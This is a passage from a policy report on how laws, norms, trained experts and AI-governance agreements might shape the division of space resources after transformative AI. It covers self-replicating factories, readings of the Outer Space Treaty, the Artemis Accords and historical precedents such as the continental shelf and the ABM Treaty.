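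Power would be a better measure than money, partly because a factory that copies itself may sell nothing for years. One percent of humanity's current power use is about 200 gigawatts, roughly the output of 200 large nuclear reactors. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, and with the efficiency that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, about 67 square kilometres of collectors would supply that much. In their model, the collectors would reach this threshold about five and a half years into a 31-year schedule. If turning rock into collectors took one year instead of five, they would reach it 18 months into an eight-year schedule. In either case, a government would have years to respond if the owner reported its collectors honestly or someone else could see them.

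An intelligence explosion is even harder to define in a statute. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so one lawyer could argue that AI was doing the researchers' work, and another could reply that people still chose the experiments. The companies would hold most of the evidence and might gain or lose billions of dollars depending on the answer.

Drafters must also decide who declares that the event has happened, and what follows if nobody does. The 1980 act had a kind of trigger: its interim rules were to give way once a treaty took effect for the United States. But only the United States could make that happen, and its companies could seek permits until it did. Under MacAskill's clause on other star systems, claims would instead remain invalid until countries agreed, so a government would gain nothing under the law by refusing to negotiate, though it could still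 repeal the law.

The seabed treaty is a less encouraging precedent. It lets a country give notice that a company it sponsors intends to mine, and the Authority then has two years to finish its mining rules. Nauru gave notice in 2021. The Authority missed the 2023 deadline, set a new one for 2025 and missed that too, according to the Congressional Research Service. In July 2026 it delayed the rules again, according to the headline of Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. A clause that requires negotiators to agree can't make them do so, but a ban that begins automatically and ends when they reach agreement would at least make companies wait for an agreement instead of going ahead without one.

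### Bad rules and expiry dates

Early laws could also make bad rules permanent. The American rule that a company owns whatever it extracts seems reasonable for a few tonnes of ice, but it could give one company much of the solar system if it is still in force when that company can take apart thousands of asteroids. By then, investors would have paid for the robots because they relied on the rule, banks would have accepted the ore as collateral, and the company may have a strong claim to compensation if Congress changes the rule.

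The 1980 act dealt with this problem in two conflicting ways. Congress declared that any treaty should let Americans who had already begun mining continue without heavy new costs. But it also disclaimed any legal or moral duty to compensate investors if a treaty made their mines less valuable. The 2015 space act has no equivalent disclaimer. Legislators could easily add one now, while there are no mines and few investors to object.

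MacAskill proposes preventing entrenchment with sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it. He suggests 20 years as a natural period, close to the 19 years that Thomas Jefferson thought any law should last. He thinks temporary rules are especially suitable where people don't yet know what the right decision is, including on the use of space resources.

His example is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders signed interim agreements in 1964. The American company Comsat began with about 61% of the votes, which other countries might have refused to accept permanently. MacAskill writes that the temporary terms helped persuade them to join. Negotiations on definitive agreements began after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later. They capped any member's vote at 40%, so the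 United States gave up some of its early advantage.

Intelsat's interim agreements, however, remained in force until the definitive ones replaced them, so the network could keep running while diplomats argued. The United States also had a reason to compromise, because a global network needs ground stations and customers in other countries. By contrast, a company that mines asteroids to build more mining robots may not need anyone else's cooperation.

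Rapid growth could also make fixed time limits too long. An economy that doubled every year would grow 512-fold in Intelsat's nine years. In the earlier scenario, with transformative AI in 2030 and annual doublings, industry would reach the limit set by Earth's sunlight in 2046. If Congress passed a space law in 2027 with a 20-year limit, it would come up for renewal a year later. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after the world had done a certain amount of computation, so that a faster economy would bring an earlier review. A law on space resources could come up for review each time power use beyond Earth grew tenfold, which takes a little over three doublings.

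An expiry date on a rule helps the rule's opponents. If a limit on mining lapses unless Congress renews it, a mining company only has to block the renewal, which is usually easier than getting a law repealed. The seabed tax expired but the right to mine did not, which works against sharing the proceeds. It would probably be better to put expiry dates on permissions and keep limits in force until legislators replace them. A company would normally keep what it had extracted before its permission expired, so the permission would also need a cap on quantity.

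A permanent ban on leaving the solar system might also outlast its purpose, still binding people who had long since worked out a fair way to settle other star systems. Forethought's "Concrete projects" list includes a moratorium on interstellar travel that would end once people could design and enforce good government across such distances, or on a fixed date such as 2100. A fixed date guards against the ban becoming permanent, but opponents would also know how long they had to wait.

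### Inspecting what leaves Earth

The same list includes two controls that national regulators could begin without waiting for a trigger. One is intense review of every payload bound beyond Earth orbit, and the other is careful regulation of the technology needed for self-replication, including its export.

Payload review could build on the FAA's existing powers. Only a small fraction of launches go beyond Earth orbit, so inspectors could examine each one closely at little cost. They would mainly look for equipment that could make most of its own parts. One shipment might be enough to start a self-copying industry, which can begin as small as the one in Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury plan. Because the US dominates launches, the review would also cover many foreign companies that have no rockets of their own.

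A determined company could send the parts on separate flights that each looked harmless. It could also launch an ordinary mine and later send it software for building copies of itself. A review at the launch site would miss this, so the licence would have to forbid such updates and regulators would have to keep checking after launch. The register that Cutie and colleagues propose would help if companies also had to report any change of purpose.

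Controls on self-replication technology would be harder to design because the robots, machine tools and chip-making equipment it requires would also drive an industrial explosion on Earth, and most governments will want that growth. Export controls could slow a rival country, but they wouldn't restrain companies at home and might widen the leading country's advantage. A narrower rule could exempt factories on Earth and require a special licence for any machine that can copy itself beyond Earth.

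Forethought estimates that the whole space industry spends only tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, so a small group of advocates might have some influence on rules like these. They would need to succeed before the first self-copying factory leaves Earth, because the machines it builds in space will never pass through a launch site.

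## Norms already in place

The non-appropriation principle has been in force since 1967, so nobody has to negotiate it or get it through a legislature before industry expands into space. But it stays relevant only if it survives the arrival of transformative AI and forbids something that a powerful government or company would then want to do.

### How a norm can work without enforcement

No court or police force can make the United States obey Article II, but an unenforced norm can still affect a negotiation. Each government compares an offer with what it would get if the talks failed, and the norm can change that outcome.

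Suppose an orderly division of some asteroids is worth 100 units in total. If custom lets the first arrival keep everything and talks fail, the leading country might get 70 units and its rival 10, while the other 20 are lost to sabotage and duplicated effort. If they agree and split those 20 units evenly, the leader gets 80 and the rival gets 20.

Now suppose there is an accepted norm that nobody takes the asteroids without consent, and that the leader would lose 40 units in trade and alliances by breaking it. Failed talks would then leave the leader with 30 units. An agreement would save 60 units, and splitting that saving equally would bring the leader's total to 60 and the rival's to 40. The rival gets 20 units more than it would without the norm, even though the leader never breaks it.

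These numbers are invented, but they show that the norm depends on the leader having something to lose from a boycott. A leader with a decisive advantage would lose nothing, so the split would go back to 80 and 20.

A norm also makes a breach easier to recognise. Without a rule, a growing fleet of mining robots looks like any other successful business, and a foreign ministry has no obvious point at which to complain. A shared rule can also help countries resist together. A government that wouldn't confront the leader alone might do so if it expected others to join, and it has more reason to expect that if they have all accepted the same rule.

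Even informal ideas might become defaults. MacAskill suggests in his Forethought essay that publicly discussing now how to handle large-scale uses of space resources could give countries and companies a starting point for negotiations. The 1963 declaration provided a starting point for the Outer Space Treaty, although it was already a formal UN text.

### Whether extraction counts as appropriation

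Governments and lawyers disagree about whether Article II stops anyone from digging up part of a celestial body and keeping it.

On the permissive reading, the ban covers the ground but not what people remove from it. The United States has held this view since at least 1979, when Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told a Senate committee that the ban applies to natural resources only while they are "in place". Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed mining laws that fit this reading. Its supporters often compare space with the high seas, where a fishing crew owns its catch although nobody owns the ocean. They can also point to the lunar rocks that American, Soviet and Chinese missions brought home, which each government treats as its own.

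The Space Review, an online magazine, describes this as the "consensus position", since Article II doesn't mention resources. The position has supporters in China too. Jinyuan Su, of Wuhan University's law school, argues that the ban doesn't extend to mining, and that states increasingly regard mining as part of their freedom to use space. Su would still prohibit property claims over resources that nobody has yet extracted.

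On the restrictive reading, taking the material is itself appropriation. Badreddine (2025), in *A Historical Perspective on Space Resource Exploitation*, concludes that the treaty's wording, as its drafters understood it, ruled out mining. On this account, the legal case for mining rests on what states have done since, as they gradually reinterpreted the treaty to suit new interests. The head of Russia's space agency said in 2020 that privatising the Moon would be illegal. Indonesia told COPUOS in 2021 that the common heritage principle applies to space resources.

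Luxembourg's Council of State, which advises on bills, had doubts about the country's 2017 space mining law. According to Badreddine, the council rejected a comparison with national mining laws, which let a company own minerals without owning the land. It reasoned that a state granting mining rights at home has sovereignty over the land, while no state has sovereignty over an asteroid. The council concluded that ownership of extracted resources was unsettled, but Luxembourg passed the law three months later.

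The record of the 1966 negotiations doesn't resolve much. A French delegate asked whether "use" of space meant only activities like launching satellites or also covered extracting minerals. The Soviet delegate replied that no human activity on the Moon could justify national appropriation, and that future developments would need their own solutions. Badreddine accepts that this answer could support either reading. The answer arguably fits a third reading better, that the negotiators left the question of mining for later.

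Under the usual rules for interpreting treaties, the parties' later conduct can settle an unclear term if it shows that they agree on its meaning. This gives supporters of mining a reason to set precedents early. In 2020 NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, one of which asked for only a dollar. NASA's stated aim was to establish that such sales are lawful. Other countries' silence can count as acceptance, so governments that disagree have to keep objecting.

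If Badreddine is right, states have already largely reversed a norm without changing its text. Article II could similarly still be in force in 2040 but forbid almost nothing.

### From a tonne of soil to the asteroid belt

The two readings make little practical difference today. If a company takes a tonne of lunar soil, about 7 × 10¹⁹ tonnes of Moon remain, and anyone else can dig nearby. But the permissive reading sets no limit on how much a company can take. Because a company would own each tonne once its robots had removed it, it could take apart an entire asteroid without ever claiming to own the asteroid, leaving no celestial body for Article II to protect.

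The main asteroid belt contains about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ tonnes of material. A company that mined one tonne in its first year and doubled its output every year would have taken all of it after 61 years. If output doubled every month, the belt would last about five years. With each doubling, the company would take roughly as much as in all earlier periods combined, so it could always argue that its latest output was only a modest step beyond what everyone had already tolerated.

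The comparison with fishing also fails at this scale, because fish can reproduce if crews leave enough of them, but an asteroid cannot regenerate after somebody turns it into solar collectors.

The definition of "celestial body" could create another gap. The Space Review quotes one legal definition that covers only natural objects that people can't move from their orbits. Under that definition, an asteroid might lose its protection once someone had engines strong enough to move it. The treaty doesn't define the term, so this definition may never prevail, but it would benefit a company that could move asteroids.

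Neither reading fits sunlight well. Light is never "in place" the way ore is, so the American distinction is hard to apply. A ring of collectors that shaded everyone farther from the Sun would look more like occupation, which Article II mentions.

MacAskill proposes building an international understanding that the Outer Space Treaty already makes de facto grabs of space resources illegal. This would not need a new treaty. Governments could state the view in COPUOS or joint declarations, and lawyers could develop the argument. Supporters of small-scale mining could agree without contradicting themselves, because a company might own a tonne of ice even if its government had no right to let it take a whole asteroid.

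Deciding where ordinary mining ends is difficult. Any precise limit would be somewhat arbitrary, and the United States might resist one that could later restrict its companies. A vague understanding would be easier to reach and would still cover extreme cases, such as dismantling a planet. It would be less effective against a company that doubled its output every year and claimed each time that it was still doing ordinary mining.

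MacAskill also advises choosing norms for small-scale uses that would still work well at a much larger scale. For ice in a lunar crater, one norm might give ownership to whoever extracts the ice, while another might bar any country's companies from taking more than a tenth of a deposit without other countries' consent. Both would allow the first few missions to go ahead. If governments later applied these norms to the asteroid belt, the first could give everything to the fastest miner, while the second would limit that miner to a tenth unless other countries agreed to more.

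A fixed limit in tonnes would also scale badly, because a limit generous enough for a lunar base would block nearly all large industry. Governments would probably abandon it once they wanted that industry. A limit set as a share of the resource would last better, but it would have to apply to countries, because a company could otherwise set up ten subsidiaries and take a tenth through each.

### The Artemis Accords

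The Artemis Accords are the most successful effort so far to spread the permissive reading. The United States drew them up for countries that wanted to join Artemis, its programme to return people to the Moon. Eight countries signed in October 2020, and 70 had signed by 17 July 2026 (SpacePolicyOnline, *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70*, 2026). Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October (Shaw, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, 2026).

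All 23 full members of the European Space Agency have signed the Artemis Accords. ISS Tracker's *Ireland and Malta sign the Artemis Accords* lists Croatia as the last EU country outside the Accords, and Croatia joined in September. The Outer Space Treaty has 118 parties, so the Accords' 77 signatories could make up almost two-thirds of them. This is substantial evidence of how a large number of states now interpret Article II of the treaty, but it doesn't show that the parties as a whole agree.

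The Accords are a political commitment, so a signatory that ignores them breaks no law. In NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), signatories affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The word "inherently" leaves a government free to argue that a particular operation is appropriation because of its size. All 77 signatories could therefore support MacAskill's proposal without contradicting the Accords. They have also committed to telling the UN and the public about any extraction, which would help others notice a large operation early.

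However, the Accords cover only the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids, along with certain orbits and the routes between these places. *The Artemis Accords and International Space Law* points out that they don't cover other bodies in the solar system or anything beyond it. They therefore leave out Mercury, which would supply the material for Armstrong and Sandberg's Dyson swarm.

SpacePolicyOnline adds that the Accords' principles apply only to governments' civil activities, not to companies or national security. Contractors are a partial exception. If NASA hired SpaceX to mine ice, the United States would have to take steps to make SpaceX follow the principles, but the Accords would require nothing of SpaceX if it mined the ice for itself.

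The safety zone provisions also scale badly. Under the Accords, a country announces a zone around its activity that covers the area where normal operations or an accident could reasonably cause harmful interference. Other signatories commit to giving notice and coordinating before operating inside it. The zone should be based on accepted scientific and engineering principles, change as the work changes, and end when the work ends. Signatories must still respect free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

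This is sensible for a lunar base, because a rocket landing nearby could spray it with rock and dust. But a zone with a radius of one kilometre would enclose all of Bennu, an asteroid about 500 metres wide that a NASA spacecraft sampled in 2020. If a self-copying factory kept working until it had used up the asteroid, the zone would last as long as the asteroid, even though such zones are meant to be temporary. Jackson Wagner, the aerospace engineer who argued for concentrating on American policy, noted that many people think the zones could lead to territorial claims.

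China and Russia have not signed the Artemis Accords. In 2021 they agreed to plan their own International Lunar Research Station, and about ten other countries have since joined. A few countries, including Thailand and Serbia, belong to both groups. The station's partners have published nothing as explicit as the Accords on who owns extracted material. Russia has complained that the Accords protect American interests. US law largely prevents NASA from working with Chinese agencies, so China could hardly take part in Artemis even if it wanted to.

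The two groups might still converge on the permissive reading, because China plans to mine the Moon and will have less reason to call mining illegal once it has done so. Every major space power would then support the norm that small-scale extraction is allowed. Support for a limit on large-scale extraction is not building in the same way, because neither group gains anything from one yet.

### The continental shelf

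Two changes in international law since 1945 show what can happen to a norm when technology makes something new possible.

In the first case, a powerful country overrode an older norm. Before 1945, most governments treated the ocean beyond a narrow coastal strip, often three nautical miles wide, as open to everyone. But oil companies were close to being able to drill further out. On 28 September 1945, President Harry Truman proclaimed that the resources of the continental shelf, the shallow seabed that slopes away from the coast, were under American jurisdiction and control. He claimed the oil and minerals but not the water above them, and promised that ships could still pass freely. Later American laws on deep-seabed and space mining similarly granted rights to resources while disclaiming sovereignty.

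Other coastal states did not organise to resist Truman's proclamation. Mexico made its own claim a month later. Chile and Peru have narrow shelves, so in 1947 they claimed the sea itself out to 200 nautical miles. In 1951 an arbitrator in a dispute over oil off Abu Dhabi found that rights over the shelf were not yet established law. But by 1958, less than thirteen years after the proclamation, governments had adopted a convention that gave every coastal state exclusive rights to the resources of its shelf.

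The 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf set the shelf's limit at a depth of 200 metres, or deeper as far as the seabed's resources could be exploited, so a country's rights could grow as its drilling technology improved. A similar rule in space would be dangerous, because the area a country could claim would grow with the reach of its robots.

### Satellite overflight

The second change produced a lasting norm. Under a 1944 convention, every state has complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, but nobody had agreed how high that airspace extends. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It passed over many countries without permission, and no government formally protested.

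This suited the United States, which was planning spy satellites and wanted a precedent for flying them over Soviet territory. The Soviet Union objected to spy satellites for several years but dropped its demand for a ban in 1963, by which time it had its own. That year the UN adopted a declaration confirming that all states were free to use space. By contrast, the Soviet Union never accepted spy planes, and shot down an American one in 1960.

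The overflight and seabed cases differed most in whether one user excluded others. Many satellites can pass over the same country, but two companies can't both sell the same barrel of oil. The cases also differed in what the norm required of powerful states. Freedom of overflight let both superpowers do what they already wanted, and the countries below couldn't have stopped them. The old seabed norm restricted US access to a valuable resource.

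Large-scale space mining looks much more like the continental shelf. A company that dismantles an asteroid leaves nothing for anyone else, and the non-appropriation principle could keep the leading country from making a fortune. The norm that permits mining is closer to the one that permits overflight, since it lets strong countries do something profitable. The permission to mine will probably survive, but the ban on appropriation is likely to come under severe pressure.

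Encouragingly, most countries would have a stronger reason to object to a claim to a thousand asteroids than they had to object to Truman's 1945 claim to the continental shelf. Every other coastal country could copy Truman's claim, so most of the governments that might have objected stood to gain. Few countries could copy the asteroid claim, and the rest would lose by accepting it. But landlocked countries gained nothing from the continental shelf either, and they couldn't prevent the change.

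The non-appropriation principle has survived one direct challenge. In 1976 Colombia and several other equatorial countries claimed the parts of geostationary orbit above their territory. Satellites in this orbit keep pace with the Earth's rotation. Other governments rejected the claim, and satellite operators carried on as before. This is weak evidence about what would happen if a major space power made a claim, because the equatorial countries had no way to take control of the orbit.

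Speed would make resistance harder. Coastal states had more than a decade to turn Truman's claim into agreed law and work out some of its limits. If the economy doubled every year, human power use would grow to the limit set by Earth's sunlight in the same period.

### Norms without working institutions

The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue in *The Outer Space Treaty Won’t Save Us From Ourselves* that the space institutions of the Cold War no longer serve their purpose effectively. The treaty depends on goodwill, with no real means of enforcement and no definitive way to settle disputes, and countries increasingly make agreements outside it. Barentine and Venkatesan compare it to the League of Nations, which failed to prevent the Second World War.

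They still conclude that the treaty "remains our best option to date", because an inadequate institution can also be impossible to replace. They say they are not scholars of war or international relations, and much of their evidence concerns weapons and crowded orbits, but their criticism also matters for resources. In the bargaining example, weak institutions would reduce what the leader loses by breaching the norm, perhaps from 40 units to 10. The rival's share would then fall from 40 units to 25, only slightly better than with no norm, even if the text of Article II stayed intact.

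Barentine and Venkatesan want the law to recognise space as an environment, and governments to make environmental effects a condition of licences. Their proposal could meet MacAskill's test for norms that scale well, though they don't present it as a way to divide resources. A rule against serious damage to a celestial body would apply fully to a company dismantling Mercury but hardly affect one drilling for ice.

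In the 2022 discussion of the 80,000 Hours guide, a researcher at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, argued for norms over formal arms control. The researcher doubted that the major powers would agree on a treaty about something as sensitive as space technology. Verification would also be hard, because a satellite that removes debris could also remove a rival's satellite. Many people working on cyber conflict had given up on treaties for similar reasons and were trying to develop norms and industry standards instead. The researcher thought this approach suited space because private companies play a large part there.

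The case applies fairly well to resources, since a self-copying factory could look like an ordinary mine. It is also a reason to base norms on visible conduct, such as breaking up an asteroid above a certain size, rather than on a machine's capabilities.

The recent norm against destructive anti-satellite tests shows how quickly norms can form. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct such tests with missiles. These tests scatter debris that other countries can track. Less than eight months later, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the same commitment. China and Russia, which had both already destroyed satellites in their own tests, voted against it.

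## Trained people and the institutions that employ them

Officials who suddenly face an urgent decision tend to turn to people they already trust, especially if those people have a proposal ready. Within two months of the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower appointed James Killian as his science adviser and brought a committee of scientists into the White House. Killian had already led a secret study for him on the danger of a surprise attack.

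Trained people could influence the division of space resources in the same way. Nobody knows whether the decision will come from the UN, the US Congress, a summit between the American and Chinese presidents, or a company. Unlike a treaty text, a person can move from one of these to another. If COPUOS never finishes its principles on space resources, a lawyer who helped draft them could still advise the White House.

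Expertise is also more likely than a treaty to survive the arrival of AI, because people keep what they know even if governments withdraw from treaties. The expertise must also reach whoever makes the decisions, which is the harder condition to meet.

The proposal needs to be detailed. Forethought suggests, for example, sharing the solar system's resources evenly among everyone alive today and reserving some for future generations. Somebody would have to work out whether people could sell their shares, and who would look after the reserved portion. An official with a week to prepare for a summit couldn't do this alone, but could use a draft from someone who had spent five years on it.

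### How long training takes

Fellowships are the quickest way to train people. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* lasts three months and accepts both beginners and experienced policy professionals from nearby fields. For researchers on space policy, the Secure World Foundation (2026) planned two fellowships of up to four months, each with a $2,500 honorarium. Open Lunar's *Research Fellowship* runs for five to eight months but takes at most eight hours a week, equivalent to at most four to seven weeks of full-time work. That is enough time to write a useful report and meet people in the field, but not to become someone ministers would consult.

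A fellowship is more useful to someone who already has standing. Calvin Duff, one of IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, spent ten years in the British Foreign Office, including two years studying Cantonese and written Chinese. Duff then took a winter fellowship at GovAI to study how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI. A space lawyer or a COPUOS delegate could learn about AI in a similar way, probably within a year or two.

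A doctorate usually takes three to six years, and the graduate then needs time to build a reputation. Funding is also scarce. McGill University's *Erin & John Collins Arsenault Fellowships* for research on sustainable space governance consist of one doctoral award of 9,500 Canadian dollars and two awards that cover master's tuition.

A diplomatic career is slower still. A new recruit might need 15 years to lead a delegation, and foreign ministries regularly move staff between subjects. 80,000 Hours warns that people who choose policy or diplomacy will probably spend much of their time on work unrelated to space. It thinks becoming a known expert could be quicker and less risky than becoming a country's delegate to COPUOS.

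In the table, the training times for fellowships come from the programmes and the other figures are rough estimates.

| Route | Training time | Time until officials might ask for advice | Fits a five-year horizon? | Fits a ten-year horizon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship for a newcomer | 3–8 months | 4–7 years | Occasionally | Yes |
| Mid-career lawyer or official learning the second field | 1–2 years | 1–3 years | Yes | Yes |
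| Doctorate | 3–6 years | 6–10 years | No | Usually |
| Diplomatic career | 15 years or more | 15 years or more | No | No |

People need to be trained before the decision on how to allocate space resources, which could come well after AI arrives. If transformative AI arrives in 2030 and industry has little reason to leave Earth until 2040, a student who starts a doctorate in 2027 could be an established expert by then. But if governments divide space resources in a hurried bargain in 2031, few people will be ready unless they are already in mid-career.

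Teaching people who already hold senior posts might be quicker still. *106 Space Leaders and Counting* (Flynn and Ashford, 2026) describes the Karman Project, which tries to build trusted relationships between space leaders across borders. The project has chosen 106 fellows since 2019, including 15 in 2026. A few days with such a group would not make its members experts on rapid expansion, but it could give experts senior contacts.

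### A very small field

80,000 Hours puts the number of people in space governance at 400 to 500, including academics, corporate planners and staff at government agencies. Its guide estimates that the few who research the very long run might together amount to one full-time researcher. Lists of people who work on space governance with the long run in mind tend to have 10 to 15 names, and Stone put their combined work at about three full-time jobs. Stone was about 90% sure of knowing everyone in the field.

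People have been trying to enlarge the field of space governance since at least 2022. That year, the Space Futures Initiative set out to start discussion groups and student research at Harvard and MIT, and the Center for Space Governance recruited summer research fellows. One reader of the initiative's first announcement doubted that space governance could become truly important before human-level AI arrived. The initiative agreed that specific regulations made before then might well not matter much, but it expected the values of leading space actors to become very important. This reasoning supports educating the people in charge more than it supports drafting rules.

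Forethought's 2026 fellowship lasted six months and had three full-time scholars, plus support and research work equivalent to one or two full-time jobs. If Stone's count didn't already include these people, the fellowship more than doubled the field while it lasted. Forethought's researchers also offer to supervise trainees working on the subject through the *Forethought* stream at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

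The fellowship has since ended, and *JordanStone's quick takes* announced that Stone and Chase Hamilton were turning the work into a separate organisation. It will try to interest existing space policy experts in long-term questions, and will research subjects including data centres in orbit and military activity beyond Earth orbit. Stone hopes it can connect the AI and space communities. Stone also expects Forethought to do less work on space because of the new organisation, which would offset part of the field's growth.

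A larger field is more likely to include someone the deciding officials would consult. If each specialist has a 5% chance of being such a person, the chance that officials would consult at least one is 54% with 15 specialists and 92% with 50. The true gain would be smaller, because specialists tend to share employers and contacts, so officials might know either several of them or none.

Forethought also proposes a permanent institute, which it calls a "CSET for space" after the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The institute would study how AI and space affect each other, and might campaign for policies that the space industry opposes. It could begin with near-term problems, such as whether orbital data centres might escape their home countries' AI regulations. Officials who found this work useful would have a reason to consult it again when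 larger questions arose.

CSET got people into government quickly. It opened in 2019, and its founding director, Jason Matheny, moved to a White House post on technology and national security in 2021. But CSET started with $55 million when Washington was already worried about Chinese technology, and a space institute might have neither advantage.

### Arms control experts and the 1972 missile treaty

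In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build very few defences against each other's nuclear missiles. The theory behind the treaty was that both countries could be safer without them. A country with good defences would have less to fear from starting a war, because its first strike would destroy many of its rival's missiles and its defences might stop the rest. Its rival would then build more missiles to compensate.

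In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler traces the treaty to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts with recognised knowledge of a subject, shared beliefs about cause and effect, and a common policy goal. Its members included economists from the RAND Corporation and physicists who had advised the armed forces. Adler argues that the American government chose their ideas as its basis for negotiation, and that these then spread to the Soviet Union.

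This took a long time. RAND researchers were studying how to protect bombers and missiles from a first strike by the mid-1950s, and the experts had a fairly complete theory of arms control by about 1961. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences were a mistake, but failed. Formal talks began in 1969 and produced the treaty in 1972, about eleven years after the experts had worked out the theory.

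The experts also needed unusually good access to civilian leaders, whose support was necessary because, according to Adler, most senior officers found the theory odd. Jerome Wiesner was staff director of a major study of nuclear defence, joined President Eisenhower's science committee, and became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. Good arguments weren't enough to persuade the other side. At the 1958 Geneva talks on preventing surprise attacks, Western delegates often said that logic should win over their Soviet-bloc counterparts, but the talks ended without agreement. American and Soviet scientists went on meeting throughout the 1960s.

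At the same pace, experts who had a theory of how to share asteroids by 2028 might see a treaty in 2039. Suppose again that transformative AI arrives in 2030 and people take three years to build the first robots. If the economy then doubled every year, industry would have reason to leave Earth from around 2040, so the treaty would be just in time. If the economy doubled every month, industry would have reason to leave in 2033 or 2034, and the treaty would be five or six years late. The experts might not have to agree on everything first, since Adler found that the arms control experts belonged to several factions, held together partly by their opposition to the same rivals.

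Other scholars give the experts less credit. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration had several aims in negotiating the ABM Treaty, including gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union. On this account, the experts may have given the president a justification for a deal he wanted partly for other reasons.

The historian Benjamin Wilson is more critical in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025). Wilson found that American strategists wanted to protect their retaliatory weapons before they had a theory of stability, and often used the theory to justify policies they already preferred. The experts represented weapons contractors and other powerful institutions, and always argued for more weapons research. They also worked hard to dismiss disarmament as unrealistic.

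If Wilson is right, the connections that gave the experts access also influenced their advice. A lawyer at SpaceX could be closer to an allocation decision than any professor, but after ten years there, that lawyer might see "first come, first served" as the only realistic rule. Wilson suspects that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential advisers of this kind. That possible influence is a good reason to fund an institute that doesn't depend on space industry money.

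The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. The theory behind the treaty had lasted thirty years in American policy, but it didn't survive long once the United States had no rival of equal strength. Experts on sharing space resources could lose their influence in the same way if one country gained a decisive advantage.

### Whether AI will replace the experts

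By the time anyone divides space resources, AI may exceed any person's knowledge of both space law and AI. A government could get a full set of options from it in minutes, so years of human study might add very little.

But besides knowledge, officials care whether an adviser has kept their secrets before and will take responsibility for bad advice. An AI system can write a proposal for COPUOS, but a delegate still has to present it and persuade other delegates not to object. Leaders may also distrust AI's advice, as Stone points out.

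Governments have a particular reason to distrust AI advice on space, because the biggest space company is also an AI company. If a government asked SpaceX's AI how much of the asteroid belt one company should be allowed to take, it would have good reason to doubt the answer. China would presumably doubt any American AI on this subject.

People may also keep deciding which questions to ask, at least for a while. A president who has never thought about other star systems won't ask an AI how to divide them, but a trained aide might. This advantage could disappear quickly. Forethought suggests that AI advisers might themselves alert heads of state to the importance of space resources.

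Trust in AI could also grow. If AI arrives in 2030 and the decision comes in 2040, officials will have had ten years to get used to AI advice, and they may prefer it to advice from a professor they have never met. Human experts would probably matter most if the decision came within a year or two of AI's arrival. That would also leave the least time to train them, which is another reason to concentrate on people in mid-career.

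AI also changes what is worth learning. Detailed knowledge of treaty law will probably lose much of its value, because anyone will be able to get it from an AI. Knowing which Japanese official can get a proposal adopted, and having that official's trust, should stay valuable for longer. AI could help a space lawyer learn about AI faster, but it can't replace relationships with Chinese diplomats built over ten years.

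### Signs that someone is well placed

Constellation runs the Astra fellowship, which lists Forethought among its mentor organisations, and reports that over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. But people can work full-time in a field for years without influencing a decision. Former fellows have also briefed senior people from several countries on how to verify what others are doing with AI, which is better evidence of influence.

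80,000 Hours gives Viktor Zhdanov as an example of somebody in the right position. In 1958 Zhdanov, a virologist and Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the World Health Assembly that countries eradicate smallpox worldwide. Nobody had pressed him to do this, and even the Soviet Communist Party took some persuading. The disease was gone by 1977. A virologist with the same plan but no seat at the assembly would probably have achieved much less, although there may be many other well-placed people whose plans failed.

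A training programme could look for similar evidence among its former students, such as officials asking them for advice unprompted or their wording appearing in a government's draft. Security clearance would help too, because governments will probably hold the most important discussions in secret. The programme could ask its students each year which officials and executives had consulted them, including any at the AI bodies covered in the next section.

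The programme could also ask staff at the White House and the Chinese foreign ministry whom they would call if a company announced tomorrow that it had started a self-copying factory on an asteroid. If none of them named a person who had studied the problem, the programme would know that its students still lacked access to these officials.

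## Direct links to AI governance bodies and AI companies

People who work on treaties, laws, norms or training usually start from space policy and try to influence whoever will divide space resources. Others could start with the governments and companies building the most powerful AI, and try to add space to the rules those actors already follow.

Large-scale industry in space needs robots that can build more robots, and whoever has the best AI will probably have those robots early. That government or company could decide what happens to the asteroids without ever having taken part in COPUOS. But it would have dealt for years with AI auditors, regulators and perhaps a foreign treaty partner, any of whom could have asked it to accept a condition about space. Using these links raises P(R | F and S) in the earlier formula, the probability that a rule still in force reaches the actor who decides.

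The argument depends on the assumption that the leader in AI will also lead in space. A company with the best model but no rockets would have to buy launches, so a launch regulator might have more power over it than an AI regulator. A country with slightly worse AI and many more rockets could reach the asteroids first, because a mining robot doesn't need the best AI. If capable models became cheap and widely available, rules for half a dozen leading developers would not cover most of the people who could use those models.

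### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". The pact calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Later reports name SpaceX instead of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because SpaceX had acquired it. A headline accompanying Telecompetitor's *FCC approves major expansion for SpaceX* links that deal to Musk's interest in data centres in space.

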